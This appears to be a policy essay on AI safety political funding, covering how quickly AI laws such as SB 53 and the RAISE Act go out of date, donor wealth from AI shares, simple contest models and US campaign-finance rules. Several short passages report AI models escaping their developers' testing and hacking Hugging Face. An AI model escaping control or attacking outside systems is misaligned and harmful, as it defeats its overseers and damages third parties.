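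Executive decisions are also easier to reverse than laws, but this matters less when AI advances quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executive decision has a 40% chance of ending each year and a law has a 5% chance. The decision lasts 2.5 years on average and the law lasts 20, so if both do the same good each year, the law is worth eight times as much. If fast AI progress also gives each a 50% chance of becoming obsolete every year, the decision lasts 1.4 years on average and the law 1.9, so the law is worth only about a third more. President Biden's order on reporting safety tests lasted less than 15 months, but during fast progress an AI law might not stay useful for much longer.

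## Can political spending keep pace with AI development?

How long an AI law stays useful depends partly on how far AI advances while legislators argue over the text and companies prepare to comply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this progress by testing models on tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have timed themselves doing. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes those people if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

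At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon doubles about 6.7 times in a two-year election cycle, growing about 100-fold. If the trend continues, it will rise from 27 hours to about 2,700 hours by the next congressional election, more than a year of full-time work.

The growth rate seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% error in the doubling time, in either direction, would put two-year growth between about 65-fold and 170-fold.

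Critics have a better case when they question how well METR's tasks represent real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizon is 33 times the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times the one in Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about 18 months, but Naam finds that the gap is widening, so useful abilities may be growing more slowly than the benchmark suggests. By contrast, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a METR investigation which found that capabilities inside Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

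### How long laws take

The table applies METR's current rate to some real AI laws.

| Law | Counting from | Until it applies | Time | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Its introduction, January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | 10-fold |
| SB 53, including the vetoed SB 1047 | SB 1047's introduction, February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 months | 80-fold |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Passage by the legislature, June 2025 | January 2027 | 18–19 months | 35-fold |
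| AB 1405 (California's register of AI auditors) | Newsom's order to speed it up, September 2026 | 2029 | At least 27 months | At least 180-fold |

AI progress was slower in 2024 and 2025, so the first three rows overstate how far those laws fell behind. But SB 53 passed about as quickly as a normal law can. Its main duties were not in the original bill. Senator Scott Wiener announced them on July 9, 2025, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, less than 12 weeks before Newsom signed the bill. In Europe, with the recent postponement, the AI Act's first high-risk duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

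Much of the delay comes after a bill is signed. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, reports that Governor Hochul signed the final text on March 27, 2026, nine months before it takes effect. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that California bills usually take effect the following January. Anything faster needs a two-thirds vote for an urgency clause, a place in the budget, an executive order or emergency powers. A safety donor's lobbyist could therefore usefully ask for an earlier effective date, though people rarely campaign on it.

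### Delay changes sides

Political inaction preserves existing rules on AI, as it does on most subjects, but the systems those rules govern can still change. Developers don't need anyone's permission to train a stronger model, so they can continue development under the old rules until new ones take effect.

Fast AI progress makes delay unusually valuable to an industry donor. In a hypothetical case where advances in AI will make a proposed testing law obsolete on a fixed date, regardless of when Congress passes it, a one-year delay removes 5% of the law's benefit if that date is 20 years away, but a third if it is three years away. A lobbyist who can't defeat the bill can do almost as well by delaying it with another round of hearings.

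Safety donors need to get new policies passed, which Kang's estimates for energy policy suggest is much harder than blocking them. They still benefit from inaction when the industry wants Congress to override state AI laws, but those laws become less worth protecting as they age.

Delay is also risky for developers, because if something goes wrong in the meantime, they may end up with a stricter rule than the mild one they put off. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that after OpenAI's own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the company asked for a tougher version of a law it had opposed.

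Legislators can also write a law so that inaction favours safety. If a developer needed approval before each release, a slow agency would delay the model instead of the safeguard, and the industry would have to spend money to get the government to act. Local bans on data centres already work like this, because nobody can build until someone repeals them. Such laws are very hard to pass because the industry has a strong incentive to oppose them. New York's legislators dropped the nearest equivalent, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, to get the RAISE Act signed.

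### A threshold that aged in 14 months

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). The vetoed SB 1047 and the final RAISE Act use the same figure. The operation count was a convenient stand-in for danger because a company can work it out before training starts. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that efficiency gains could let companies train riskier models with fewer operations.

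Developers were soon able to advance the frontier with models trained below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were below that threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the count includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. SB 53 counts that stage too, so the figures are comparable. A reply to that post points out that the largest models, such as Mythos, may still exceed the threshold.

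Anthropic probably remains covered as a company, since the law applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. What changes is how much of the law reaches its smaller models. The text, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), works out like this:

| Duty in SB 53 | Does it reach a covered company's models below 10^26? |
|---|---|
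| Follow and publish a safety framework | No |
| Publish a transparency report at release | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | No, the law only encourages it |
| Make no false statements about managing catastrophic risk | No, because this part of the law defines that risk only for models above the threshold |
| Protect whistleblowers who report catastrophic risks | Yes, for general-purpose models of any size |

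Of these duties, only the whistleblower protection still applies to the smaller models, and a company that never crosses the threshold has none of them. The Carnegie Endowment cited the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models fell below the threshold even though US government tests found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Lowering the threshold would help for a while. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has already objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs because he thinks it would burden smaller developers. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks puts leading models at roughly 10^27, which is hard to reconcile with what Kaplan disclosed four days later. If efficiency improved fivefold a year, for example, models as capable as today's borderline ones would fall below the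 lower threshold after about 17 months. Kaplan discusses another possible measure, how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. That measure excludes everything the model learns from reinforcement learning, so it might become outdated too.

It would have been better to let a state body or official update the threshold without a new law. SB 1047 would have given this job to a state office from 2027, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the law's scope, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the final text only requires the Department of Technology to send legislators recommendations once a year. A specialist who had kept that clause in the bill might have done more for the law than a large advertising campaign supporting it.

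Some gaps in AI laws exist from the start. SB 53 also failed to cover the OpenAI hack, an omission Wiener calls a mistake in Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law, a loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or injury or amounts to a catastrophe. Legislators could have written this requirement more broadly in 2025.

### Some wins can be updated

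People who favour passing imperfect laws early can argue that later laws build on them. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in which governments risk entrenching rules that don't work if they act too soon, and leaving the public exposed if they wait. In their view, SB 53 eases this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that legislators can use when writing the next law. Disclosure requirements also go out of date more slowly than numerical thresholds.

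Events since 2025 give this argument considerable support. New York requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law, so three states now have one (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)). California has also revisited its own law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, a November 2026 statement from the governor's office, sets out recommendations for mandatory outside testing, emergency shutdown powers, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Outside audits and the ability to shut a model down were both in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, so the people who paid to develop those ideas lost the bill but saw his administration recommend them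 two years later.

These are still only recommendations, though, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. If legislators turn them into an ordinary bill next year, it will probably apply from January 2028. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which AI comes close to fully automating Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. That forecast may well be wrong, but if it is right, the cap on self-improvement would take effect just after the automation it was meant to control.

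### What lasts and what expires

Advertising loses its value faster than anything else a political donor can buy, because its effect on voters fades quickly. The benefit may last longer if it helps win a seat, since a House term is two years and a Senate term is six. A one-off campaign for a bill has less lasting value if the bill fails, unless it leaves behind an organisation or a list of supporters.

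The text of a draft bill can stay useful for a surprisingly long time, as SB 1047 shows, but legislators who copy it can also copy its errors. At least two states now have the 10^26 training-compute threshold in their laws, so correcting it will take at least two campaigns.

Rules that require frequent reviews go out of date more slowly. SB 53 makes large developers review their safety frameworks once a year, and METR's trend implies that the time horizon grows tenfold in that time. A Massachusetts proposal would have independent evaluators assess catastrophic risks every four months, in which time the horizon would slightly more than double. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal has divided the large developers.

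Agencies with discretion can respond without waiting for legislators. New York's new AI office, for example, may add reporting requirements by regulation, although the statute sets the threshold. But an official who dislikes the law can use the same discretion to enforce it weakly, so a donor who wants such an office to work has to keep watching it. This matters most at the beginning, because Ziosi and colleagues expect California's approach to be shaped for years by its first decisions on which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports.

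Spending on staff is probably the most adaptable, because people who drafted a bill last year can work on an executive order this year. Such staff also seem scarce. Moses cites Nikola Jurkovic's estimate that only about 15 full-time staff work on AI safety legislation in California. The $8 million that Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores would pay for ten more for four years, assuming each costs $200,000 a year.

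But staff trained with a donor's money can leave for other jobs. Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, now works at the California office that receives SB 53's incident reports, which is about as good an outcome as a funder of policy research could hope for. Another of the paper's writers has gone to Anthropic, and one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI.

### Spend now or keep a reserve?

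Nobody knows which decisions will matter most in 2027, so it helps to have a reserve that can go to any of them. Someone who holds AI shares may also expect the reserve to grow.

If a donor's money would double in a year, but there is a 50% chance that the decision the donor cares about will be over by then, waiting breaks even only if twice the money has twice the effect. Usually the effect grows much less than that. Kang's estimates imply that doubling the spending on a single policy increases its effect by only about 22%, so the expected effect of waiting would be 1.22 × 0.5, or 61% of the effect of acting now. The donor can avoid most of that loss by spreading the larger sum over several decisions, if enough good ones are left.

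The calculation also assumes that money is useful as soon as a donor spends it. That is roughly true of advertising, which a campaign can buy within days, but a policy team may need a year to hire people and earn trust. Newsom's order on AI safety came out on September 18, 2026, with recommendations due on November 16. The four outside experts who advised on the recommendations included a former acting head of the White House science office and a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. A donor who started recruiting a policy team on the day of the order would have had almost no chance of contributing to the recommendations.

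This favours paying for people early and keeping the reserve for what they may later need, such as a quick round of advertisements or a lawsuit. Those people should work on decisions that could still go either way. Moses expects California to pass some kind of emergency shutdown power without more campaigning, and gives higher priority to requiring companies to accept independent evaluators. If that forecast is right, spending another million dollars on campaigning for the shutdown power would achieve very little, even if the power turns out to be important.

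## Do industry and safety donors' political funds grow together?

A safety donor who keeps a reserve in AI shares may be much richer by 2028, but the industry donors on the other side may be too. How much the extra money helps the safety donor depends on how much of its gains each side spends on politics.

### Where the money comes from

Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave about two-thirds of the industry network's disclosed money, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave nearly all the rest, according to Citation Needed. Venture capitalists invest other people's money in young companies and keep part of the profit, so a boom in AI companies makes them richer. The Brockmans' wealth depends heavily on OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026, according to a briefing by AI Coachella Valley (2026). No chipmaker is among the network's listed donors, and Nvidia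 has put its political money into lobbying.

Safety donors' largest fortune by far is in Anthropic shares, which began trading on November 19, 2026. Each of the seven founders holds about $20 billion in shares, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and each sold about $280 million in the offering. Employees' shares and options were worth over $270 billion at the first day's closing price, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and in 2025 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit. They also founded Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion to causes including AI safety.

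Some of the money for AI rules depends little on AI share prices. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Guardrails Alliance gets some of its funds from teachers' unions. The main funder of You Can Push Back made his fortune in cryptocurrency. A fall in AI share prices would not directly reduce what these donors can give.

A general boom or slump in AI would still move the wealth of both networks' main donors in the same direction. The day after Anthropic's listing, its shares fell from about $97 to $85 amid a general drop in technology shares, reducing the value of the founders' holdings by roughly $20 billion. Competition between the companies could move the donors' wealth in opposite directions, since Anthropic's founders might gain from taking customers that OpenAI loses.

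### Capacity and giving

Political giving is tiny compared with this wealth. The founders' share sales at the listing raised almost $2 billion before tax, about 25 times what all the AI super PACs spent on the 2026 congressional elections. The $3.15 million that people at Anthropic gave Public First's super PACs equals just over $1 for every $100,000 of employee equity at the listing.

The true figure may be higher, because the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, does not name its donors. It had raised $80 million by the end of June, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that $20 million of this came from Anthropic itself. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. But even if its employees had given all of the other $60 million raised by June, that would be about 0.02% of their equity.

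Part of the reason is that people cannot easily spend paper wealth. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. But some had an earlier chance to sell. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that in February the company was planning to let employees sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion. Investors offered up to $6 billion, but employees sold less than that because they preferred to keep their shares, according to SightsIn Plus.

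Employees who kept their shares did well financially, since the company was worth around $1.1 trillion the day after it listed. But anyone saving the money for politics missed the chance to spend it on the 2026 elections.

Political groups also compete with other causes for donors' money. The founders have promised 80% of their equity to philanthropy, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but global health and animal welfare charities hope for some of this money too. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes from the company's filing that the promise is voluntary and revocable. Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares, and tax rules also favour charities over political groups.

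Even a small share of AI philanthropy would change politics considerably. AsiaOne cites a rough estimate that the leading AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. If donors put 0.5% of that into politics, they would spend $185 million a year, more than twice the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on federal races over the whole 2026 cycle.

Industry donors have different reasons to hold back. National AI rules that suited the industry would help every developer, including those that hadn't paid for the campaign. Most of the industry has let Leading the Future's four main donors pay. Giving can also be embarrassing. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI staff protested. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a representative of Ron Conway, a venture capitalist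 who gave much less, said Conway regretted his donation.

### One election cycle

The two sides' funds did not grow together during 2025 and 2026. NOTUS (2026) reports, from a filing, that Leading the Future's main committee had raised $50.3 million by the end of 2025. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026, and the public records show no large gift after that. Yet Anthropic's valuation roughly tripled between February and November, and AI companies in general attracted very large investments.

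Citation Needed's total for the super PACs rose from $75.8 million in July to $80.8 million later, probably because the tracker counted a $5 million transfer between two of the committees twice. The named donors add up to only about $75.9 million. The network's nonprofit may have raised more without disclosing it.

Safety donors started spending later than the industry and kept spending. By mid-October, safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on congressional races, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). As of November 6, Gage counts $44.4 million spent by super PACs that wanted stronger AI rules and $27.9 million by industry super PACs. Citation Needed gives a higher figure of $37.6 million for Leading the Future, an industry super PAC, but this is still less than the safety side spent.

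This order of events fits safety donors reacting to industry donors better than it fits rising share prices driving both. But the election calendar also explains why money arrived in 2026, and AI systems escaping their developers' control gave people another reason to donate. One election cycle with two main networks is too little data to establish a correlation between AI wealth and political giving. AI valuations mostly rose throughout, so nobody has seen what these donors do in a long slump.

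Spring 2027 will provide a better test. If political donations from Anthropic employees rise sharply once they can sell their shares, and donations from employees of other AI companies do not, a lack of cash was probably limiting Anthropic employees' giving.

### A simple contest

The simplest model of a political contest sets each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the money. Gordon Tullock, the economist who asked why there was so little money in politics, also developed this kind of model. If safety donors spend *S* and industry donors spend *I*, then

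*safety side's chance of winning = S / (S + I)*

An extra dollar for the safety side raises this chance by *I* / (*S* + *I*)². Suppose safety donors have $20 million and industry donors have $100 million. The safety side wins one time in six, and another $1 million raises its chance by 100/120², or 0.69 percentage points. The table shows what happens when the funds grow.

| Change | Safety fund | Industry fund | Safety side's chance | Effect of another $1 million for safety |
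|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $100 million | 16.7% | 0.69 percentage points |
| Both double | $40 million | $200 million | 16.7% | 0.35 percentage points |
| Only industry doubles | $20 million | $200 million | 9.1% | 0.41 percentage points |
| Only safety doubles | $40 million | $100 million | 28.6% | 0.51 percentage points |

When industry's and safety donors' political funds both double, the safety side's chance of winning stays the same, but $1 million is half as large relative to all other spending. A safety donor's dollar also does less when only the other safety donors get richer, even though the safety side becomes more likely to win.

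Higher stakes can offset the fall in a dollar's value when both funds grow. If a win is worth $1 billion to the safety donor, another dollar is worth $6.90 at first and about $3.50 after both funds double. If faster AI progress also raises the value of winning to $2 billion, the dollar is worth $6.90 again. In general, if both funds grow by the same factor, the value of winning must grow by at least that factor, or the donor's dollar loses value.

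### Public support and saturation

The model leaves out voters. One way to include them is to multiply the safety fund by *w*, the number of industry dollars each safety dollar can offset. If public support makes *w* equal to 3, the safety fund's $20 million counts as $60 million. The safety side's chance rises to 37.5%, and another $1 million adds 1.17 percentage points.

Doubling both funds still halves this effect. But if fast progress doubles both funds and also raises the weight from one to three, because voters start to pay attention to AI, another $1 million adds 0.59 percentage points, close to the original 0.69. Much more support can make extra money less useful, because the safety side would probably win anyway. With the original funds and a weight of 20, the safety side wins 80% of the time and another $1 million adds 0.80 points, compared with about 1.2 points at a weight of three.

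The weight depends on the decision, and is probably lower for preemption, which divides voters, than for AI rules in general. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is stronger evidence that the issue matters to voters than polls that only measure whether people think regulation is urgent, but it doesn't separate concern about testing rules from concern about electricity bills.

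The weight can also fall far below one. In Kang's energy study, opposing a policy was more than 20 times as effective as supporting one. If the same applied to a new AI testing law, the weight would be 1/20 and another $1 million would add only about 0.05 percentage points. That estimate is uncertain, but it suggests the outcome could depend more on whether safety donors are defending a law or asking for one than on whether anyone's fund doubles.

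Another weakness is that the model treats money as the only influence on the result. Suppose party loyalty, news coverage and the candidates' qualities together count for as much as another $100 million on each side. Another $1 million for safety then adds only about 0.2 percentage points, and doubling both funds reduces that gain by about a fifth instead of half. The stronger these other influences are, the less the growth of rival funds matters, but only because money has less effect on the result.

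Advertising saturation makes the growth of funds matter more. If voters in one district stop noticing advertisements after each side has spent $5 million, another dollar there is worth nothing, even if the stakes double. With $19 million for Bores and $8 million against, Bores has a 70% chance of winning under the simple model, which doesn't account for how late much of that money came.

A richer donor can avoid saturation by paying for more races or more kinds of work, but this takes people as well as money. Brad Carson told CNBC in July that Public First planned to spend in 50 to 60 races; by late October it had spent in 14.

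### When spending provokes more spending

Some safety donors gave in response to industry donors. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he decided to donate after seeing Leading the Future's fundraising, because he worried politicians would be too scared of the group to speak up. Public First Action's organisers said their donors gave out of anger at super PAC attacks on candidates who support AI rules, though the organisers have an interest in describing their donors this way.

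Counter-spending is a bigger risk for the side with more money. If safety donors have $20 million and industry has $100 million, another $1 million from safety donors gains them 0.69 percentage points when industry doesn't respond and 0.56 when industry matches it. The gain falls to zero only if industry adds five dollars for each extra safety dollar. Extra industry spending gains nothing if safety donors add just 20 cents for each dollar, and it hurts industry if they add more. For each side, the break-even response per dollar is the opponent's fund divided by its own.

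Leading the Future may have helped its opponents raise money by announcing a huge fund when organised opposition was small. It hoped to scare politicians, but it also alarmed potential donors to the other side. Hashim thinks its founders underestimated how much money AI safety supporters would raise against them, including from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

By the end of the 2026 elections, safety donors faced the same risk. By Gage's totals, a dollar from safety donors does harm if it provokes more than 63 cents from the industry, or about 85 cents by Citation Needed's higher industry total. Leading the Future has money left and says it will return in 2028, so safety donors could provoke a response by boasting that they outspent it. Provoking a response is less of a risk in lobbying, where the industry still spends far more than they do.

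Even without anger, higher stakes could make both funds grow. If each side chose its budget only to maximise its own expected gain, and winning was worth the same to both, each would spend a quarter of that value. Doubling the stakes would double both budgets, and each side's last dollar would still bring back exactly one dollar. Real donors spend far less than this. The $79 million that AI super PACs together spent would fit a contest worth only about $160 million to each side, which is implausibly low when the companies affected are worth around $1 trillion each. Tullock's puzzle therefore applies to AI too, and both sides could spend far more if they became convinced that money worked.

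### Are there really two sides?

Industry and safety donors agree on some issues. CNBC found that both networks support some safeguards and want to protect children online. Leading the Future spent $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Hashim and Irwin. Counting all of the industry network's money as opposition to safety rules makes the contest look harder for the safety side than it is. If only half of the industry's $100 million opposes a particular rule, the safety side's chance of winning rises from 16.7% to 28.6%, and another $1 million in safety spending adds 1.02 percentage points instead of 0.69.

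Money for stronger rules is also split among different policies. Gage separates donors who fear advanced AI itself from those she calls AI populists, who mainly object to who controls it. Guardrails Alliance is in the second group, so a safety donor cannot rely on its money in a fight over an obscure testing standard, even though most totals count that money on the safety side.

Anthropic's success also enriches companies that are not safety donors, such as Google, which opposed SB 1047. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic worth about $316 billion together, more than twice the founders' combined holdings. Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested in it, according to Fortune (2026). A rise in Anthropic's value can therefore give companies that employ industry lobbyists more new wealth than it gives the founders, although these companies are already so rich that it may not change their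 political spending.

Safety donors who hold Anthropic shares have commercial interests. For example, rules that cost a large developer little might keep smaller rivals out. But strict rules could hurt Anthropic. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Cameron that the company's future could depend on how the midterms affect AI regulation. An Anthropic employee who donates to a candidate promising strict limits on new models may be acting against their own financial interest.

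For donors who hold Anthropic shares, the conflict of interest is strongest over rules that would delay or block the company's own models. Anthropic's published framework would let the government do this, but supporting such a power in general is easier than supporting its use against a product that shareholders are counting on. Selling shares would reduce a donor's conflict, but the founders will keep control of most shareholder votes even if they give away nearly all of their shares.

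If half of the $20 million safety fund came from people who would not support such a rule, only $10 million would be left to fight for it against the industry's $100 million. The safety side's chance of winning would fall to 9.1%, but another $1 million would raise it by 0.83 percentage points instead of 0.69. Donors with no stake in an AI company may therefore get the most for their money on the rules that Anthropic's shareholders would find hardest to accept.

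## Which legal routes are open to safety donors, and how fast are they?

US law prevents a safety donor who has just sold $10 million of AI shares from giving the money to whoever would use it best. It caps some political gifts at a few thousand dollars. Others are unlimited, but the law restricts how recipients can use them. It also bars some of the people who know most about AI from funding elections at all.

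The caps below come from the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). A 501(c)(3) is a charity and a 501(c)(4) is a social welfare nonprofit. The last column is a rough estimate for organisations that already exist.

| Route | Most one person may give | What it may do | Are donors public? | Tax treatment | How soon the money can work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate campaign | $3,500 per election | Anything the campaign needs | Yes, above $200 | Not deductible | Same day |
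| Ordinary PAC | $5,000 a year | Give candidates $3,500 or $5,000 per election | Yes, above $200 | Not deductible | Days |
| National party committee | $44,300 a year | Support the party's candidates | Yes, above $200 | Not deductible | Days |
| Super PAC | No limit | Independent expenditures | Yes, but sometimes only after the vote | Not deductible | Days |
| 501(c)(4) | No limit | Unlimited lobbying, some election work | Usually not | Not deductible, but no capital gains tax on donated shares | Days for advertising, months for a new team |
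| 501(c)(3) | No limit | Lobbying up to $1 million a year, no election campaigning | Usually not | Deductible | Days |
| Private foundation | No limit | Grants that it does not earmark for lobbying | Yes | Deductible, within tighter limits | Weeks or months |
| Donor-advised fund | No limit | Grants, mostly to charities | Usually not | Deductible at once | Days or weeks |

The caps apply to each recipient. The Supreme Court struck down the overall limit on a person's donations in 2014, so someone who supports 30 candidates in both the primary and the general election can give them $210,000 in total.

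A new 501(c)(4) only has to notify the IRS that it exists, while a new charity usually has to apply for recognition and may wait months. A new PAC can give a candidate up to $3,500. That limit rises to $5,000 once the PAC is six months old, has more than 50 donors and has supported five candidates.

### What a charity may spend on lobbying

Charities may not campaign for or against candidates, but they can lobby. By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial" part of a charity's work, and that term is vague. A charity can instead choose a fixed allowance under section 501(h) of the tax code. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* lists this allowance as 20% of the first $500,000 of the charity's annual spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million.

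A charity that spends $2 million a year may therefore put $250,000 into lobbying. One that spends $17 million reaches the $1 million maximum, and one that spends $100 million has the same limit. According to Political Law Briefing (2026), no more than a quarter of the allowance may go to grassroots lobbying, which asks the public to contact legislators. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and may lose its tax exemption if it lobbies too much over four years.

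These limits matter less when the executive makes the decisions, because they cover only attempts to influence legislation. A charity can advise an agency on a regulation, send the White House task force a draft audit standard, or publish nonpartisan research on a bill without using any of its allowance. Deductible donations can therefore pay for much of the expert work needed for the main federal AI decisions of 2026.

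### Foundations and donor-advised funds

A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one family or company and makes grants to others. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* lists lobbying and attempts to influence a specific election as spending that triggers a special tax. The tax starts at 20% of the amount spent and rises to 100% if the foundation does not correct the mistake.

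Foundations can still support charities that lobby, provided they do not earmark the money for it. In an example from the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a charity tells a foundation that a small part of its work is lobbying a state legislature about mental health laws. The foundation gives it a general grant and owes no tax, even if the charity later uses the grant for lobbying. So an AI safety foundation can fund an organisation that employs an audit expert, but cannot pay that expert to get a particular audit bill passed.

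A foundation can give to a 501(c)(4) for public education or other charitable work, but this takes more paperwork. Under the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, the foundation must make sure the money goes only to the stated purpose, collect full reports from the recipient and submit its own reports to the IRS.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gets the tax deduction when the money goes in and can recommend grants years later, which suits people who have suddenly become rich and have not yet chosen causes. But the money can never go to a candidate or a super PAC. An Anthropic employee who puts shares into such a fund in 2027 has ruled out using them in the 2028 election.

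### What a political gift costs after tax

Tax deductions make charitable gifts cheaper than political ones. Under new rules, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million in cash to a charity in 2026 can't deduct the first $25,000, which is 0.5% of income. Deducting the other $975,000 saves the donor at most 35% of that amount, or $341,250, in federal tax. With the maximum saving, the gift costs the donor $658,750, the same as a gift of $658,750 to a 501(c)(4). The political gift is then the better choice only if each dollar the 501(c)(4) receives does more than about 1.52 times as much good as a dollar the charity receives.

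The difference disappears for small gifts, because the first 0.5% of income given to charity isn't deductible. Someone with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000 gets no deduction.

A donor who sells $1 million of shares that originally cost almost nothing keeps about $762,000 after federal tax at 23.8%. Donors avoid that tax if they give the shares directly to a charity or a 501(c)(4), as Transformer explained in a correction to its article on staff donations. They still owe it if they give the shares to a super PAC or a campaign, because the tax code treats that as a sale.

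The table shows which gifts would cost this donor the same, ignoring state taxes.

| What the donor gives | To a charity | To a 501(c)(4) | To a super PAC or campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $1 million | $658,750 | $658,750 |
| Shares that cost almost nothing | $1 million | About $552,000 | About $421,000, after selling them |

For a donor whose wealth is mostly in old Anthropic shares, a dollar for a super PAC has to do almost 2.4 times as much good as a dollar for a charity. A 501(c)(4) looks better on these figures, but it may owe tax itself if it sells the shares and spends the money on elections.

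### Who may not pay for elections

AI companies recruit worldwide, so the US ban on foreign political donations affects many potential safety donors. The FEC's *Foreign nationals* (2017) explains that people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents (green card holders) may not give to candidates, parties or PACs in federal, state or local elections, or to a president's inaugural committee. A researcher on a temporary work visa can't give until they get a green card, which often takes years.

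Foreign nationals also may not take part in other people's decisions about election spending. In one case, four foreign directors of a US company joined an American colleague in voting to set up a $50,000 fund for donations. The American alone then ran the fund, but the company and the foreign directors still had to pay a penalty. Colleagues who pool their money and vote on which candidates to support could break the same rule if any of them is a foreign national.

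Under the ban, a foreign national may still pay for lobbying or for advertisements about AI policy that are unrelated to an election, and may volunteer for a campaign.

Federal contractors face a similar ban. They may not give to candidates, parties or super PACs in federal elections from the time they start bidding or negotiating until the contract ends, according to the FEC's *Federal government contractors*. Their employees may give their own money. A contractor may also run a PAC that its employees fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line*.

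The penalties have been small. The first contractor fined for giving to a super PAC paid $34,000 over a $200,000 gift, according to the National Law Review. But losing the government's goodwill could hurt a company that depends on it more than the fine would.

### Anthropic's restricted gifts

In February 2026, Anthropic announced its first $20 million for Public First Action, which it had barred from using the gift to influence federal elections. Most people took the gift for election money when it was announced, and Bloomberg Government headlined its report *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). According to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after the publication asked whether the gift complied with the ban on contractors' donations.

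That ban may explain the restriction, since Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement. But the ban covers only federal elections, and Anthropic went further than it requires in July, when it gave another $20 million and wrote that neither gift could be used to influence state or local elections either. If the government cut off a supplier so completely that it had no federal contracts or negotiations left, the ban would stop applying and the company could give unlimited amounts to super PACs.

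Public First Action can use Anthropic's money for advertisements that come close to campaigning. One of its advertisements said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked people to call him in support of AI safeguards. Transformer notes that the IRS does not necessarily count this as political activity, because the advertisement does not tell anyone how to vote.

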